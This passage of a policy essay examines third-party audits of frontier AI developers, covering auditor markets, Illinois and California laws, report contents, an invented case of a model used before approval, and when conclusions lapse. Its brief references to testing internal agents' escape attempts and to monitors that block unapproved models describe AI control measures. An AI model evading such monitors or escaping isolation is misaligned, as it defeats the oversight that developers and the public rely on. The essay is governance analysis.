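The AICPA responded by changing its guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may compare several of a firm's reports, often about five. If the firm used the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every client, the reviewer should class the work as "nonconforming", meaning it didn't follow professional standards in some material respect.

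Five of a firm's reports are enough to show that it is reusing a template, since any two copied reports will match. They are less useful for finding occasional bad work. If one in ten of the firm's audits is poor, a random sample of five has only about a 41% chance of including a poor one.

Frontier developers are less likely to buy a $6,000 audit, but fabricated meeting minutes could mislead their auditors too. An auditor who receives neat minutes from a safety committee should interview the members separately and check whether the committee's decisions delayed or changed any release.

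### The argument over a market of auditors

Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors who compete for developers' business will always put speed and cost ahead of safety. Like Zeltser in his criticism of AIUC, he points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that disliked a rating could go to another agency, so an agency that refused to give generous ratings lost customers immediately, while the penalties for inaccurate ratings came years later and were too small to threaten it.

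Scholl is replying to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill. In Scholl's summary, Fathom wants the government to set safety outcomes and license private verifiers to check whether developers achieve them. Developers who chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

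Fathom argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political decisions, and that competing verifiers would find better ways to measure safety. Scholl doubts the first claim, pointing out that the evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics. The second is somewhat persuasive, since nobody yet knows the best tests for many of these risks.

He also doubts that licences would make verifiers strict. A verifier could do the minimum the government requires and compete on price. Some customers might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because they want new features and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

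The SOC 2 market partly supports Scholl's argument, because vendors there compete on speed. But companies also pay their financial auditors, and lenders still find those reports useful, so an audit can be useful even when the client pays for it. Client payment probably matters more for AI safety. Lenders lose their own money when accounts are wrong and can demand a better auditor, while the possible victims of a pandemic have no such influence over an AI developer.

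One solution is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. Scholl mentions random assignment but thinks it would remove the reward for inventing better tests. A regulator could keep some of that reward by planting known problems and assigning more audits to the firms that find them. Illinois already divides the cost of running its act among large developers, and it could fund audits the same way.

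The final version of SB 813 is weaker than Fathom's plan. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early draft under which a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed private body had certified its model. Anyone suing the developer would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier.

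### Checking the auditors

Illinois created no body to inspect or discipline the auditors it requires. California can investigate an auditor once someone reports a violation, and AB 1405 protects the auditor's employees who report one. But a developer that got an easy audit is unlikely to complain, and most outsiders will never see the evidence.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write standards for assessing AI systems and procedures for suspending auditors. The legislature gave a narrower version of this work to an existing agency. The Malackowskis want auditing to be a full profession, with accreditation, peer review and a way to hold auditors accountable for bad judgement.

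An oversight body could do the most good by repeating some of the audits. If it picked two of six frontier audits at random each year, each audit would have a 33% chance of being repeated. If an auditor did careless audits of the same developer three years in a row, the chance that at least one would be repeated is about 70%. The inspectors would need access to confidential evidence, which adds a risk of leaks, but they could reduce that risk by reading the evidence at the auditor's office.

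### What the report should contain

The table lists what readers need to find in a report on a frontier developer, and whether the Illinois and California laws require each item. The examples are invented.

| Part | Example | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Every model trained or used from January to June, except two in government data centres | Partly | Yes |
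| Criteria | The developer's safety framework, version 4, and the 2028 edition of the modules | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Modules omitted, and why | Open-weight release, because the developer has published no weights | No | Partly |
| Access refused | Internal messages from the research department | Partly | Yes |
| Tests | Matched 40 models to their approvals and planted 50 violations | Yes | Yes |
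| Exceptions | One model ran before approval | Yes, if material | Yes |
| Opinion | Qualified on internal use, unqualified on the other subjects | Whether the developer "substantially complied" | Results, and whether the developer followed its safety rules |
| Redactions | Four pages on network design, removed for security | Yes, with reasons | No |
| Lapse conditions | Ends for internal agents if they gain internet access | No | No |

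Illinois also requires the report to name the people who did the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest, and give the auditor's assessment of whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the rules. For each material deviation, the auditor must explain what happened and why. Without the reason, a test missed during a power cut would look the same in a table of exceptions as one a manager cancelled to meet a launch date.

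The entry on refused access should state what the auditor could not find out as a result. For example, "We could not tell whether engineers objected to the March release" is much more useful to a reader than "The company did not provide some messages."

Neither law requires the auditor to list the developer's vague promises or include the exact criteria in the report. A reader could therefore learn that a company "substantially complied" without learning that it had promised little.

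### One unapproved model and four possible opinions

Suppose a developer requires its head of safety to approve every new model before anyone in the company uses it, and has software meant to block unapproved models. Staff used 40 new models during the year. The auditor checks all 40 against their approval records and finds that engineers used one, M-17, before the head of safety had approved it.

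The criterion requires the developer to prevent such use, or to find and stop it promptly. The auditor can't choose an opinion until they know more about what went wrong:

| What else the auditor finds | Opinion | How the conclusion might read |
|---|---|---|
| A separate monitor spotted M-17 within ten minutes, staff shut it down, and the other 39 models had approvals | Unqualified, with the exception listed | "In our opinion, the controls over internal use met the criterion." |
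| Nobody noticed for nine days, because one team had an old tool that avoided the block | Qualified | "Except for the failure affecting one research team, the controls met the criterion." |
| Any researcher could switch off the block, and staff used 22 of the 40 models before approval | Adverse | "The controls over internal use did not meet the criterion." |
| The developer has no deployment logs for seven months, so the list of 40 may be incomplete | Disclaimer | "We could not get enough evidence and do not express an opinion." |

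M-17's later test results shouldn't change the opinion. If M-17 turned out to be harmless, the developer was lucky, because nobody knew that when the engineers started using it. The results may still affect how urgently the developer has to act.

M-17's abilities and permissions matter. If it could break into other companies' systems and had internet access, ten minutes might be enough to cause serious harm. In that case, the auditor could reasonably give a qualified or even an adverse opinion because of that one failure.

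Missing evidence doesn't always lead to a disclaimer. If the only missing logs were from one office over one weekend, the auditor could give a qualified opinion that excluded them. But if the auditor suspected that somebody had deleted them on purpose, the problem would be much wider, because the company's other records might be unreliable too.

A developer that has broken its rule might try to get a clean opinion by admitting the failure in its written statement. An auditor could then truthfully conclude that the statement was accurate. The auditor should therefore state directly in the opinion whether the controls met the criterion.

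The result would be less clear in Illinois, because the act doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviation". One auditor might decide that 39 approvals out of 40 was substantial compliance, while another might think that nine unnoticed days with a dangerous model was not. Auditors could reduce the confusion by giving one of the four standard opinions alongside the answer the law requires.

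### When a conclusion should lapse

An annual audit can leave new models unchecked for more than a year. Suppose an auditor publishes a report in March 2029 that covers 2028. That report wouldn't cover a model released in February 2029, and the next report wouldn't appear until March 2030, 13 months after the model's release.

Illinois requires an audit every year, but not an extra one after a new model or a serious incident. The developer must publish a report with each new model that includes how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply without involving any.

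The auditor can deal with this by stating which events end each conclusion. Most events affect only part of the report:

| Event | Conclusion that lapses | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The developer starts using a new model | Conclusions about its capabilities, safeguards and behaviour | Capability screening, any triggered modules, and the approval records |
| Internal agents gain a new permission | Conclusions about isolation and monitoring | Attempts to escape, and planted violations |
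| The developer rewrites its safety framework | Conclusions about promises that changed | A comparison of the old and new wording, then tests of the new promises |
| A serious incident happens | Conclusions about the failed control and anything that relied on it | Tests of the repair, and a search for the same fault elsewhere |
| The auditor learns that evidence was false | Possibly the whole report | Everything that depended on that evidence |

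Conditions that make conclusions expire too easily would make the report useless. If every edit to a system prompt caused a conclusion to expire, most of the report might lapse within a week, and readers would start to ignore the warnings.

The developer will usually be the first to know that a condition has occurred, so its contract with the auditor should require it to tell the auditor within a few days. The contract should also let the auditor announce that a conclusion has lapsed. Otherwise, the developer could keep advertising a clean report after the audited model had been replaced or had caused an incident.

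After a serious incident, a firm other than the original auditor should also examine why the last audit didn't reveal the weakness. The original auditor would have an interest in deciding that no reasonable person could have found it. The new firm may still conclude that the auditor did good work and the fault appeared later.

### Who controls publication

In Illinois, the auditor writes the report, and the developer has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy on its website and to send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer can make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

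The act gives the state no clear right to the full report. If officials ask for access, the developer can give them a redacted version. Yet the act exempts full reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

The auditor can't easily check these redactions, because the developer makes them after the auditor has finished. But the rules on redaction are in the same section of the act as the framework, so the following year's auditor could examine whether each redaction was necessary. That check is useful, but readers might wait a year to learn that the developer had hidden something important.

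California doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives the report to the company that commissioned it. An auditor with the SB 813 credential has to send the state an annual report, but that report covers the auditor's methods and funding, not its findings about any particular developer.

Developers have good reasons to want some control over the report. A detailed account of how M-17 got past the block could help someone get another model past it. An auditor might not recognise every sensitive detail, so it makes sense to let the developer read a draft and propose redactions.

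The developer shouldn't make the final decision about whether readers learn of a failure. Desai says an auditor must be able to stand by its evidence when a developer disputes a finding or tries to narrow it. The contract could let the auditor write the public summary and attach a short statement on whether the redactions make the published version misleading. For M-17, the public version could omit how the old tool avoided the block but still state that nobody noticed for nine days and that the opinion was qualified.

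Even without such a contract, Illinois's ban on misleading statements offers some protection. A developer could be fined for summarizing a qualified opinion as a clean one, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. A vague summary such as "the auditor identified opportunities for improvement" would be harder to punish, especially if the details were redacted.
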